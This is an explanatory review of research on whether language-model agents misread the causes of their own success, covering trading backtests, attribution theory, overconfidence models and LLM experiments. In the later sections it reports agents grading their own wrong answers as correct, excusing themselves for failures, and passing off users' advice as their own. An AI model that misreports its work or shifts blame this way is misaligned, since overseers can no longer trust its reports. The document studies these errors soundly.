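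For the longer test, Li and colleagues used fixed methods to choose shares from companies that were in the S&P 500 at the time, including some that later left the stock market. With randomly chosen shares, buying and holding returned an average of 6.7% a year, compared with 4.5% for FinAgent and −0.1% for FinMem. When the shares were recent winners, FinAgent beat holding by 14.0% to 9.9% a year, but its risk-adjusted return was much worse. Neither system had a significant alpha, and most of the advantage reported earlier disappeared. The models' training data may have covered some of this period, which should have improved their results.

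Trying many strategies and reporting only the best is another way to mistake luck for skill. If 10 strategies have no skill, the best will still look about 1.6 standard deviations better than average, and the best of 100 will look about 2.5 better. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, had language models search for trading strategies, recorded every attempt, and raised the standard for passing to account for the number of attempts. None of the models' strategies passed, although ordinary passive investments did. But this correction can't detect look-ahead. When Gencay included a strategy that secretly used future prices, it passed every statistical test.

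More capable models have the same problem. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models on trading Chinese shares over the period January 2024 to April 2026, with company names and dates disguised. GPT-5.5 made 61%, while the market index rose 37%. When daily contributions were added up and averaged over repeated runs, exposure to the market added 40.0 percentage points to GPT-5.5's return and investment style added 11.8, but its choice of individual shares lost 14.9. Nine of the ten models lost money on their choice of shares, and the tenth, Claude Opus 4.7, gained 0.2 points.

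Someone who saw only the 61% could easily take GPT-5.5 for a skilled stock picker. These trading studies don't show whether GPT-5.5 would make the same mistake about itself, because none of them asked models to explain their profits. Zhu and colleagues had the models state their confidence in each order and found calibration errors of 0.25 to 0.43. But being too sure that an order will succeed is different from believing that past orders succeeded because of one's own skill.

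### Does no significant alpha mean no skill?

A year of trading is too short to detect most realistic levels of skill. The alpha of a typical run in Wang's study had a standard error of 7.2% a year, so it had to reach about 14% to be significant. A model with a true alpha of 5%, more than most fund managers achieve, would have missed that threshold about nine times in ten. Reducing the standard error to half the true alpha would take about eight years of data for an alpha of 5%, and more than fifty for an alpha of 2%. Gencay likewise concludes that confirming a moderate edge takes either decades of data or a large number of separate bets.

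The 20-year test only partly avoided this problem. When FinAgent traded recent winners, its estimated alpha was 6.6% a year, but with a $p$-value of 0.35 this could easily have been chance.

A short test can also give the opposite result when it is revised. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the first version of the StockBench benchmark reported that most models failed to beat buying and holding, while the revised version reported that most succeeded. The shares in the revised test had returned only 0.4%, which is easy to beat.

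Wang's best answer to the objection is to combine the runs, which gives an average alpha of −2.3% a year (95% interval −4.7% to 0.1%). That is fairly strong evidence that these agents, as a group, had no useful skill at choosing shares in these three periods. It doesn't rule out skill in an individual agent. Sonnet 4.6's alpha averaged 1.6% over its three blind runs (1.8%, −0.5% and 3.6%), and if its standard errors were typical, its true alpha could be anything from about −7% to 10%.

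Some evidence also points the other way. *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (2026) describes a system that combines language models with other trained networks and trades with company names hidden. The main version had a better return for its risk than the S&P 500 fund in all 20 runs. Its scores for individual shares also correlated slightly with later returns (0.015), and the correlation vanished when the researchers shuffled the scores. This suggests that the system had found a real but very small effect. The 20 wins are less impressive than they sound, because runs in the same market can all benefit from the same conditions, and two other versions won only 12 and 10 times out of 20.

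A learner can also have a real skill that its environment doesn't reward. Wang's agents were 1.5 to 2.8 times as likely to buy a share after good news about a company's results or outlook as after other good news. This preference was sensible, because when such news about ten closely followed companies came out outside trading hours in 2026, their shares moved 1.6% in the direction of the news, relative to the market, by the end of the next day. But the agents could buy only at the next opening price, after other traders had reacted, and any remaining gain was too small to measure. The agents may have read the news competently but had no way to profit from it.

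## How learners come to take credit for success

Psychologists have been asking people to explain their successes and failures for decades. This field is called attribution theory, where an attribution is a judgement about what caused an outcome. It goes back to Fritz Heider, who distinguished internal causes, such as ability or effort, from external ones, such as an easy task.

Bernard Weiner extended the scheme. Lumen Learning's *Social Psychology and Self-Presentation* explains that he classified causes by whether they are internal or external, whether they are likely to change, and whether anyone can control them. A programmer might fix a bug through ability, which is internal and stays much the same from day to day, or through effort, which is internal but can vary. An easy bug and a lucky guess are both external causes, but luck is less stable, since a project may have easy bugs for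 months.

People who credit a success to a stable cause, such as ability, expect to succeed again. This makes some mistakes about the cause hard to notice. A programmer who credits ability for fixing bugs that were just easy will correctly expect to fix the next easy one, and will discover the mistake only when faced with a hard one.

People also tend to take more credit for success and less blame for failure than the evidence allows, which is called self-serving attribution. According to Simply Psychology's *Attribution Theory*, a 2020 meta-analysis by Allen and colleagues of 69 studies found that this bias is moderate and depends on the conditions.

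### Expecting to succeed

In *Self-Serving Biases in the Attribution of Causality*, a 1975 review of experiments on how people explain their successes and failures, Miller and Ross argued that much of the evidence could be explained without assuming that people want to think well of themselves. They found some support for the idea that people take extra credit for success, but very little for the idea that they protect themselves by denying responsibility for failure.

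Miller and Ross argued mainly that people usually try to succeed and expect to, so they see success as the result of what they did and failure as a sign that something interfered. *Attributing the causes of group performance* traces this reasoning to Bem (1972) and adds that someone who expects to fail would instead blame themselves for failure and credit outside help for success. Miller and Ross suggested that most people, and college students in particular, have succeeded often enough to expect to succeed again.

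Bayes' rule shows how much difference an expectation can make. Suppose a patch fails a test, and one test in ten is broken and fails every patch. A programmer who expects 95% of their patches to be good should conclude that the test is probably at fault:

$$\Pr(\text{broken test} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.05} \approx 69\%$$

The same calculation gives 18% for a programmer who expects only half their patches to be good. Neither programmer is protecting their self-image. But if only half of the first programmer's patches are actually good, 18% is the right answer for both, and the first will blame the tests far too often.

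Miller and Ross also pointed out that people whose results improve can see those results change with their actions. People who fail whatever they try see no such connection, and may reasonably doubt that their actions affected the outcome.

### How success can teach overconfidence

*Learning to Be Overconfident* (Gervais and Odean, 2001) models self-serving attribution mathematically. The trader in the model starts with accurate beliefs and becomes overconfident through experience.

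In each period the trader receives a signal about the dividend a share will pay. The signal is either correct or pure noise, and the trader's ability is the probability that it is correct. Ability is either high ($H$) or low ($L$), and the trader doesn't know which, but starts with the correct probability $\phi_0$ that it is high. At the end of the period, the dividend reveals whether the signal was correct. If it was correct in $s$ of the first $t$ periods, Bayes' rule gives the probability of high ability as

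$$\phi_t(s) = \frac{H^s(1-H)^{t-s}\phi_0}{H^s(1-H)^{t-s}\phi_0 + L^s(1-L)^{t-s}(1-\phi_0)}$$

A biased trader gives each success too much weight as evidence of high ability. Gervais and Odean represent this with a number $\gamma$ greater than 1, replacing $H^s$ with $(\gamma H)^s$ in both places it appears. Failures keep their proper weight, which agrees with Miller and Ross's finding that the bias appears mainly after success.

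The same formula works for a coding agent. Suppose that able agents fix a certain kind of bug 95% of the time and less able ones 90%, and that an agent is equally likely to be either. One success is then very weak evidence of high ability:

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.90} \approx 51\%$$

If the agent doubles the weight of success ($\gamma = 2$), it gets a very different answer:

$$\frac{2 \times 0.95}{2 \times 0.95 + 0.90} \approx 68\%$$

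The next table continues the example for agents whose success rates exactly match their ability.

| Record | Correct belief in high ability | Biased belief | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 success in 1 attempt | 51% | 68% | 17 points |
| Able agent, 19 in 20 | 58% | 100% | 42 points |
| Able agent, 190 in 200 | 97% | 100% | 3 points |
| Less able agent, 18 in 20 | 40% | 100% | 60 points |
| Less able agent, 180 in 200 | 2% | 100% | 98 points |

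The able agent's overconfidence rises at first because its biased belief climbs sharply after a few successes, when there is still little evidence. It then falls as the evidence comes to justify a high opinion of its ability. The less able agent stays overconfident because it succeeds nine times for every failure, and each success roughly doubles the odds it assigns to being able, while each failure only halves them.

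With a milder bias, less able learners also recover in the end. They do so if $\gamma$ is below

$$\gamma^* = \frac{L}{H}\left(\frac{1-L}{1-H}\right)^{(1-L)/L}$$

Easy tasks are worse for a biased learner because they give it many successes to overrate and few failures to correct the error. When able agents succeed 95% of the time and less able ones 90%, the limit on $\gamma$ is only about 1.02. On harder tasks, with success rates of 60% and 40%, it is 1.22. If $\gamma$ is 1.1 on those harder tasks, a less able agent with a typical record overrates its chance of being able by 5 percentage points after five attempts, 14 after 25, and 1 after 100.

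Gervais and Odean concluded that traders should, on average, be most overconfident early in their careers. Overconfident traders rely too much on the signals they receive, trade too heavily and make less money.

### Traders after a slightly profitable week

Traders who take more risk after making money aren't necessarily overconfident, because a rational trader who is still learning about their own ability might do the same. But a week that ends up 0.01% and one that ends down 0.01% are almost identical evidence about ability, so a rational trader should respond to them in almost the same way.

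Ben-David, Birru and Prokopenya (2016), in *Uninformative Feedback and Risk Taking*, studied 3,103 people who traded currencies through a broker in Poland between 2010 and 2012. Half of their trades lasted 16 minutes or less, so skill could have little effect on the results. Ben-David and colleagues measured how much each trader's activity changed from one week to the next, and found a jump at the point where the earlier week's result went from loss to gain. The change in average trade size was 12 percentage points higher after a week that ended just above zero than after one that ended just below it, and the change in the number of trades was 55 points higher.

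When they compared only traders with similar experience and similar activity in the earlier week, the second figure shrank to 13 points, while the first stayed about the same. The next week's returns did not jump at zero, so the traders were responding to a difference that did not predict their future results. As Gervais and Odean predicted, the response was strongest in traders' first weeks.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation less well. Traders also made more trades after large losses. Of those who gave up, 78% had lost money the week before, while only about 56% of all trading weeks were losing ones, so they didn't treat every loss as bad luck. Ben-David and colleagues also observed trades rather than beliefs, and a small win might lead people to bet more because it puts them in a good mood or because they feel they are playing with someone else's money.

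### Counting the gains one has sold

The currency traders made money on 63% of their trades, yet only 16% of the traders were ahead when they stopped. They closed winning trades quickly and held on to losing ones, and their average loss was more than twice their average gain. This habit, which economists call the disposition effect, can make a bad trader's record look good to anyone who only counts wins.

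*Disposed to Be Overconfident* (Gödker, Odean and Smeets, 2025) argues that ordinary investors judge their ability by comparing the number of stocks they have sold at a gain with the number they have sold at a loss. Suppose able investors pick a rising stock 60% of the time, less able ones do so 40% of the time, and the two types are equally common. An investor buys ten stocks, of which five rise and five fall, and sells only the five that rose. Based on all ten purchases, the chance that this investor is able is 50%. Counting only the five sales, the investor would put it at 88%.

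To test the idea, Gödker and colleagues asked 1,479 clients of a Dutch financial institution to estimate how their 2019 returns ranked among those of all its clients. Among investors with the same actual rank, estimates were slightly higher, by 0.36 percentile points, for each additional gain an investor had sold, net of losses. The average estimate was the 56th percentile, close to the average true rank, the 55th.

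Their memories were less accurate. Although a correct answer earned them €10, the 415 who answered questions about their sales remembered an average of 4.2 gains, when the records showed 2.2. They remembered their losses about correctly.

To test whether selling winners makes people confident, Gödker and colleagues ran an experiment with 301 other people in which a computer decided what to sell. A survey can't establish this effect, because a vain person might both prefer selling winners and claim a high rank. Each participant chose 18 shares, trying to pick the kind that was more likely to rise, and the computer sold eight of them during the experiment. For one group it sold, whenever possible, shares that had gone up, and for the other, shares that had gone down.

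Both groups picked about 5.8 of the better shares and made almost the same profit, and everyone could see the gains and losses on shares they still held. Yet when asked to estimate their chance of finishing in the top half of a group of ten if they played again, people whose winners had been sold said 59% on average, and the others said 47%. Accurate answers would have averaged 50%. This is better evidence than the currency trades, because Gödker and colleagues asked about beliefs directly and the random assignment rules out vanity as the cause of the difference. However, they didn't pay participants for accurate answers to this question, so some may not have thought hard about it.

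### When rejected candidates disappear

An investor can look up the shares they still hold, but many decisions leave no record of how the rejected options would have turned out. In 1978 the psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth asked why people remain confident in judgements that research has shown to be poor. Part of their answer was that people have trouble looking for evidence that could prove them wrong. People may also see outcomes only from the options they chose.

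Suppose 80% of the applicants for a job would do it well, and an employer picks among them at random. About 80% of the new employees will do well, which looks like a good record even though choosing them took no skill. The employer never finds out that about 80% of the rejected applicants would have done well too.

Real skill would make little difference to the success rate. An employer who is twice as likely to hire any given good applicant as any given bad one will hire well 89% of the time. Over 20 hires, that means about 18 good employees instead of the 16 expected from hiring at random, a difference that chance could easily produce. Even an employer with backwards judgement, who is twice as likely to hire any given bad applicant as any given good one, will hire well two times in three.

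The employer may also train the people they hire, which raises the success rate further without improving the employer's judgement. To measure their own skill at choosing, employers would have to hire some of the applicants they wanted to reject and see how those hires did, which few employers would want to pay for.

Seeing failures doesn't always solve the problem, either. In a later review, Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) observed that people can find a causal explanation for contradictory evidence that fits their existing view of how things work, so the evidence strengthens that view instead of changing it.

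### Blaming the team and making it worse

*Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) showed that an overconfident person can reason correctly from disappointing results and still end up further from the truth. In one example, a team member disappointed by the team's results concludes that the others are less talented or lazier than expected. The team member then takes more control, which makes the results worse and seems to confirm the low opinion of the others.

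Here is a version with numbers. A manager's ability is 50, but she is certain it is 60. Her team's quality is also 50, and she has to learn it from results. She also decides how much freedom to give the team, and a better team should get more. On average,

$$\text{output} = \text{her ability} + \text{team's quality} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,|\text{freedom} - \text{team's quality}|$$

At first she judges the team correctly and gives it the right amount of freedom, 50. She expects an output of 110 and gets 100. Since she won't question her own ability, she explains the shortfall by lowering her estimate of the team's quality to 43.3. She cuts the team's freedom to match, and output falls again.

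| | Quality she believes the team has | Output she expects | Output she gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 110 | 100 |
| After one revision | 43.3 | 103.3 | 96.7 |
| After two | 38.9 | 98.9 | 94.4 |
| After three | 35.9 | 95.9 | 93.0 |
| In the end | 30 | 90 | 90 |

She stops revising at 30, because her results then match her expectations. More data won't help her, since nothing surprises her any more.

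If company rules had prevented her from changing the team's freedom, her estimate of the team's quality would have stopped at 43.3. She would have judged the team unfairly, but output would have stayed at 100. The damage also grows faster than the penalty for each point of mismatch. If each point lowers output by 0.8 instead of 0.5, she ends up believing that the team's quality is zero, and output drops to 60.

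Underconfidence does much less harm. A manager who thinks her ability is 40 is pleasantly surprised at first and gives the team too much freedom. Output then falls short of what she expects, which moves her opinion of the team back towards the truth. She ends up with an output of 96.7, or 95.6 if mistakes do more damage.

Overconfidence isn't always this harmful. Suppose output depends only on how hard the manager works and on her and her team's combined ability. If she overrates herself by 10 and underrates the team by 10, the errors cancel, and she still works the right amount. Heidhues and colleagues show that the spiral occurs when the best action depends much more on the environment than on the person's own ability, or when the two affect it in opposite directions. Delegation fits the second case, because a better manager should delegate less and a better team should get more of the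 work.

The theory has experimental support. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* reports that letting overconfident people experiment and gather new information did not correct their beliefs, and sometimes made those beliefs worse.

### Which of these need self-esteem?

Neither selective feedback nor counting only closed trades requires vanity. Selective feedback can mislead any learner that sees results only from the options it chose. A coding agent that kept notes on finished repairs but deleted its abandoned attempts would have the same problem as a trader who counts only closed trades. Misguided learning requires an unchanging high opinion of oneself, which can be maintained by self-esteem or by a line of code that fixes a program's estimate of its own success rate at 90%. Whether remembering extra gains depends on vanity is less clear, because people may do it to feel better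 about themselves or just because they think about their gains more often.

Only the claim that people take credit for success because they want to feel capable assumes self-esteem. Gervais and Odean's $\gamma$ can represent that desire, but the mathematics would be the same if a program overweighted success for some other reason.

A single success can't even distinguish this bias from ordinary ignorance about others. An agent that weighs evidence correctly, but wrongly thinks that less able agents fix the bug only 45% of the time, will also reach 68%. Failures are more informative:

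| Agent | Belief in high ability after one success | After one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs the evidence correctly | 51% | 33% |
| Doubles the weight of success | 68% | 33% |
| Thinks less able agents succeed only 45% of the time | 68% | 8% |
| Doubles the weight of success and dismisses failure as bad luck | 68% | 50% |

Even the last pattern wouldn't prove that the agent favours itself, since it might judge any agent's record the same way. An experimenter could check by showing it the same record twice, once labelled as its own and once as another agent's, and comparing the answers.

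## Whether language models misread the causes of success

Suppose a coding agent fixes 90% of bugs when the bug reports name the faulty file, but 30% when they don't. The file names account for 60 percentage points of its success rate. If the agent sees only reports that name the file and credits its success to its talent for tracing errors, it has misread the cause.

To test for this mistake directly, an experimenter needs a real result that the model produced, the known cause of that result, and the model's explanation of it. The cause is the hardest to establish, because a plausible story about a run isn't evidence of what caused the result. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that blaming a failure on an earlier part of a run requires changing that part and running the agent again. The same should apply to successes. To show that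 the mistake is self-serving, the experimenter also needs the comparison described earlier, in which the same record is labelled as another agent's.

None of the experiments below does all of this for a success, though several come close in one respect or another.

### Telling a model that it succeeded

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 language models for 30 human biases. Its test of self-serving attribution describes a management task and tells the model that it either succeeded or failed. The model then rates, on a seven-point scale, how far internal factors explain the result. The score is the difference between the ratings after success and after failure, divided by the larger rating, so a 5 after success and a 2 after failure give a score of 0.6.

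OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.59. That was well above average, since the bias ranked only twelfth of the 30 by average strength across the models.

A second test checked for an illusion of control, the belief that one has more influence over an outcome than one does. In the prompt, the model has just taken charge of an activity that typically succeeds 50% of the time, and it must estimate its own chance of success. GPT-4o scored 0.15, which corresponds to an estimate of about 59%. Some versions of the prompt added that the model knew the activity very well or had full freedom in running it. A human manager with that knowledge or freedom might reasonably expect to do better than average.

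These tests are now mainly of historical interest. The models are old, and they hadn't done any of the tasks, so their successes and failures had no true cause and no rating could be wrong. Miller and Ross also argued that someone who expects to succeed can sensibly rate success and failure differently.

The self-serving test also lacks a comparison with someone else's results. Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, asked three models to explain the successes and failures of other people, such as a student called Amina who came top of her programming class or failed it. The models chose between effort, ability, the difficulty of the task and luck. From the probabilities $p$ that a model gave to the four answers, Raj and colleagues calculated

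$$d = (p_{\text{effort}} + p_{\text{ability}}) - (p_{\text{difficulty}} + p_{\text{luck}})$$

A positive $d$ means the model favoured internal causes. The models tended to attribute success to internal causes and failure to external ones, except the smallest, Aya Expanse 8B, which mostly chose difficulty and luck for both.

A model gains nothing by crediting Amina's success to her ability and blaming her failure on a hard exam, so this pattern doesn't look self-serving the way it would if the models had been explaining their own results. GPT-4o's 0.59 might instead reflect a habit of explaining success and failure differently, whoever is involved. Raj and colleagues, who were studying social bias, found that the explanations also varied with a person's gender, nationality, race and religion. Because the people were invented, their results had no true causes, so the study can show that a model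 treats groups unequally but not which explanation is right.

### Seeing an effect where the data show none

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, gave models data in which the apparent cause made no difference. Suppose 100 patients take a pill and 40 recover, while another 100 don't take it and 40 of them recover too. Psychologists measure the strength of such a relationship by its contingency:

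$$\Delta P = \Pr(\text{recovery} \mid \text{pill}) - \Pr(\text{recovery} \mid \text{no pill}) = 0.40 - 0.40 = 0$$

Carro and colleagues generated 1,000 medical scenarios with zero contingency, each listing 20 to 100 patients one by one. They asked three models to rate the treatment from 0 (ineffective) to 100 (totally effective), with 50 meaning "quite effective".

| Model | Average rating | Share of zero ratings |
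|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 76 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 20.5% |

Knowledge of real medicines doesn't explain the ratings, because they were slightly higher for invented treatments such as "Glimber medicine".

A cautious answer might be a little above zero, because with ten patients in each group, a treatment that really raised the recovery rate by 20 points could easily show no effect by chance. Carro and colleagues also suspect that models avoid the ends of a scale, and they did not test people on the same version of the task, but these caveats do not justify an average rating of 76.

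A coding agent that made the same error about itself would credit its debugging method for a success rate it would have had anyway. Carro and colleagues had models judge a pill's effectiveness from other people's results, so they didn't test whether models make this error about themselves.

### Lessons from lucky and unlucky runs

A mistaken explanation matters more if it changes what the agent does next. Some agents write lessons after a run and read them before later runs. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested whether these lessons let chance in one run influence the agent's next decision.

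Nakayashiki built 256 synthetic worlds. In each, an agent has to do a routine job, such as a backup, with one of two tools that differ only in reliability. In a log of at least 180 runs per tool, the better tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%. In a scripted previous run, one of the tools either succeeded or hit a temporary error. Nakayashiki assigned these outcomes, so it was luck when the better tool failed or the worse one succeeded.

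Eleven models read the scripted runs and wrote lessons from them using the instructions of ReasoningBank, an existing memory system with separate instructions for successes and failures. A fresh session of the same model then saw the log, the result of the previous run and one note from memory, and chose a tool for the next run. The note was either the lesson from that run, the lesson the model had written for the opposite outcome, or an irrelevant fact about the job. Nakayashiki published the analysis plan before the main experiment, which produced 90,084 valid answers in October 2026.

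The table shows how often the models chose the worse tool:

| Previous run | Lesson from that run | Lesson from the opposite outcome | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better tool failed (bad luck) | 11.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Better tool succeeded | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Worse tool succeeded (good luck) | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Worse tool failed | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Nakayashiki's main measure is how much more the choice depended on luck with the lesson than with the irrelevant note. For the better tool, this is

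$$(11.6 - 0.1) - (0.4 - 0.1) = 11.2 \text{ points}$$

For the worse tool it is

$$(0.4 - 0.0) - (0.3 - 0.1) = 0.2 \text{ points}$$

The second figure could easily be chance (95% interval −0.1 to 0.5).

Models varied widely around the average. When given the lesson from an unlucky failure, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 28%. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose it.

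In one world, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that if one backup tool fails, the agent should immediately try the other in the same run. That is reasonable advice for the middle of a run, but in the next session the agent applied it to the start of a new run and chose a tool that had worked 196 times out of 365 over one that had worked 309 times. In another world, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a very different lesson: "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)."

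Some of the switching may have been reasonable. The effect was 4.2 points in the half of the worlds where failures were logged as independent one-off events. It was 18.1 points in the other half, where a model could suspect from the logs that the tool was still broken. The lesson alone didn't cause the switching, since models that read the same lesson after a success chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time. Nakayashiki didn't test a note that only restated the failure, so the lesson's advice may matter less than its reminder that the failure happened.

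### Did the models learn too much from success?

The models hardly moved towards the worse tool after its lucky success, and they moved much further after an unlucky failure. This does not fit the simple explanation that models are overconfident because they learn too much from their successes, like the biased trader in Gervais and Odean's theory. Such a learner should have moved towards the worse tool after the lucky success.

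This is only weak evidence against the simple story, because the log made it very hard for a model to learn too much from a lucky success. In a sample world that Nakayashiki prints, the better tool had worked 202 times out of 240 and the worse one 145 times. To see the two tools' success rates as equal, a model would have to count one of the worse tool's successes as 360. A model that only doubled the weight of success would still choose the better tool every time, so the experiment would miss its bias.

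Giving too much weight to a failure can't explain the 11.6% either, because one failure would have to count as about 95 failures to make the better tool look worse. The models probably followed the advice in the lesson or suspected a current fault.

The instructions may also have contributed to the mistake. After a failure, ReasoningBank prompts the model to think about why the run failed and how to prevent it, which implies that the decision was wrong. When Nakayashiki added a note telling the model to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand, the share choosing the worse tool fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. It fell to 3.1% when the model received the same neutral instruction after successes and failures, which allowed it to say that nothing needed to change.

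The cause of the outcomes is clearer in this experiment than in any other so far, because Nakayashiki set them. But a script carried out the runs, so the model's ability played no part in the result, and the lessons were about tools. A model could decide that a backup tool was unreliable without changing its opinion of its own ability.

### Who gets the blame

People tend to explain their own failures by circumstances and other people's by character or ability, a pattern psychologists call actor-observer asymmetry. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested six models for it in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, using 200 descriptions of failures that GPT-5.1 wrote so that either of the two parties involved could be at fault. Half described an agent working for a human user, and half described one agent planning the work and another carrying it out.

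Each model judged every failure twice, once as the agent that failed and once as an outside reviewer. Each time, it chose between an internal cause, such as faulty logic, and an external one, such as vague instructions. The table shows the number of failures out of 100 for which the model's two answers differed. "Excuses itself" means that the model chose the external cause as the agent and the internal cause as the reviewer, and "blames itself" means the reverse.

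| Model | Human user: excuses itself | Human user: blames itself | Two agents: excuses itself | Two agents: blames itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 1 | 23 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 1 | 23 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 17 | 1 | 23 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13 | 2 | 31 | 8 |
| QwQ-32B | 18 | 3 | 25 | 4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 4 | 29 | 3 |

Changes in one direction were more common than changes in the other, so the role did affect the answer. If the models had just been inconsistent, the two would have been about equally common. But when the other party was a human user, the models blamed the agent in 55 to 95 cases out of 100 even while playing that agent, so the effect doesn't mean that they usually make excuses. GPT-5.1 blamed the agent most often.

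Li and colleagues also ran a test in which the true cause was known. The small model Qwen2.5-7B answered questions about financial reports and wrote database queries, using evidence that a search step had found. A failure counted as external if the search had missed necessary evidence, and as internal if the evidence was there but the answer was still wrong. Other models then had to classify each answer as correct, an external failure, or an internal failure.

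When the models considered each case as both executor and reviewer, their accuracy was 43% to 55% on the financial questions and 34% to 56% on the database queries, where always saying that the answer was right would have scored 65%. Changing role shifted the blame in the self-excusing direction in 10% to 25% of cases. However, Li and colleagues had told the models to act as a "defensive" executor or a "critical" reviewer, so some of that difference came from the prompt.

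Unlike most studies, this second test has both a known cause and an explanation to compare with it. But the models were explaining another model's work, and they had to give causes only when something had gone wrong, so the test doesn't show how a model explains its own success.

### When the record itself is wrong

An agent can also go wrong before it considers causes, by recording failures as successes. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, studied agents that store each answer with a grade and later consult similar past cases. Outside the laboratory, there may be nobody to grade the answers, so the model grades its own.

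On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. These figures can't be used to rank the models because the checks on the true answers differed. Regrading by other models helped little. When Asadolahi and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to correct Haiku's grades, the grades' correlation with the truth rose only from 0.22 to 0.32, partly because the two models tended to misjudge the same answers. A checker that looked up outside evidence raised the correlation to 0.81.

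The grades matter because the agent uses them to decide which memories to trust. Asadolahi and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop. If $e$ is the share of tasks the agent gets wrong, $\ell$ the share of wrong answers it marks as right, and $s$ the share of right answers it marks as right, then the share of its trusted memories that are wrong is

$$p = \frac{e\,\ell}{e\,\ell + (1-e)\,s}$$

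Wrong memories can in turn cause more errors:

$$e = e_0 + \kappa p$$

Here $e_0$ is the error rate with only correct memories, and $\kappa$ measures how much wrong ones mislead the agent. On a set of 1,534 database questions, the researchers estimated $e_0$ at 0.32, $\kappa$ at 0.38, $\ell$ at 0.76 and $s$ at 0.90. At an error rate of $e_0$, 28% of the trusted memories would be wrong. Those wrong memories would raise the error rate to 43%, which would make 39% of the next trusted memories wrong, and so on until the share settled at 45%. The actual share was 42%.

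The agreement isn't strong evidence of a feedback loop. The 32% error rate comes from questions for which the agent had retrieved only correct memories, and those questions may have been easier. An agent with no memory got 47.6% wrong, and with that error rate the first formula gives 43% without any feedback. Asadolahi and colleagues found that wrong memories went with more errors at every level of difficulty, but these levels may be too coarse to rule out a difference in difficulty.

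Correcting the grades helped. The agent answered 52.4% of the questions correctly without memory and 54.0% with memories it had graded itself. Its accuracy rose to 56.9% when simple checks, such as whether a query crashed or returned nothing, lowered the grades of suspicious memories.

These figures also show how an agent could overrate itself without misjudging why it succeeded. If it answers 54% of questions correctly and grades itself at the rates above, it will record a success on about 84% of them. If it then estimates its ability from this record, the estimate will be 30 points too high, even if it correctly credits its tools and luck. Asadolahi and colleagues didn't ask the models why they had succeeded, so their study doesn't show whether models misread the causes of success.

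### Knowing what influenced an answer

The closest research to a direct test examines whether models can report what influenced them. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) gives a model outside information, such as a user's suggestion or a tool's output, and checks whether the model correctly reports using it. To find out whether the information affected the model's answer, the study uses four counterfactual answers per question, which show how the model answers when the information changes.

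If outside information made no difference to an answer, the model produced the answer itself, and its explanation can be compared with that measured cause. In about half of such cases involving tool outputs, labels attached to the data or claims of expertise, the small model Qwen3-8B wrongly credited the outside information. It therefore understated its own role in answers it would have produced anyway.

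*XYEval* (2026) found an error in the other direction. When users gave agents misleading advice, the agents often presented it as their own idea, and first-person statements such as "I think" more than doubled. An agent that does this could take credit for a user's good suggestion. In this experiment, though, the advice was bad and the agents that followed it mostly failed, so they were claiming someone else's mistake as their own. "I think" may also be just a turn of phrase.

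Neither study examines why an answer was *right*. An experimenter could extend the first to do so by selecting the questions that a model answers correctly only with a user's suggestion, then asking the model how much of the success was its own.

### Imitation or a mistake in learning?

If a model does give a flattering explanation, it may be imitating its training text, in which many people credit their hard work for a success and blame an unfair exam for a failure. A model told in its prompt that it has succeeded can continue in the same way without having drawn any conclusion from results. Alternatively, the model may learn the wrong thing from its record, and so expect too much or choose badly the next time.

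Imitation is enough to explain the results of tests in which only a sentence or a role changed. Malberg and colleagues' self-serving test gave models no record to learn from. Imitation also fits the findings that models explain other people's successes and failures differently and that they make more flattering predictions when a question is about "you".

Models may not imitate human bias faithfully. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that models, like people, judge the same statistical reasoning differently when someone else does it, but that the effect is stronger in models. The models' answers were also nearly uniform, even with a setting that makes them more random, whereas people disagree with one another. The models seem to show consistently what is only a tendency in people.

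Carro and colleagues point out that the models' causal illusions pose a difficulty for the imitation reading. People usually form such illusions through experience, for example by taking a pill and then feeling better, so a system trained on text might be expected to avoid them. They still conclude that models reproduce causal language without understanding causality, but their experiment can't rule out that the models used the patient data and weighed them badly.

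Nakayashiki's results are better evidence of a mistake in learning, because the lessons changed later choices and not just the wording of an explanation. But the same agent can both imitate human explanations and learn the wrong lesson. After a failure, a model might write a lesson in the style of a human post-mortem, which looks for something to fix, and a later session might act on that lesson. The imitation would then have led to a mistake in learning, even though the model's parameters never changed.

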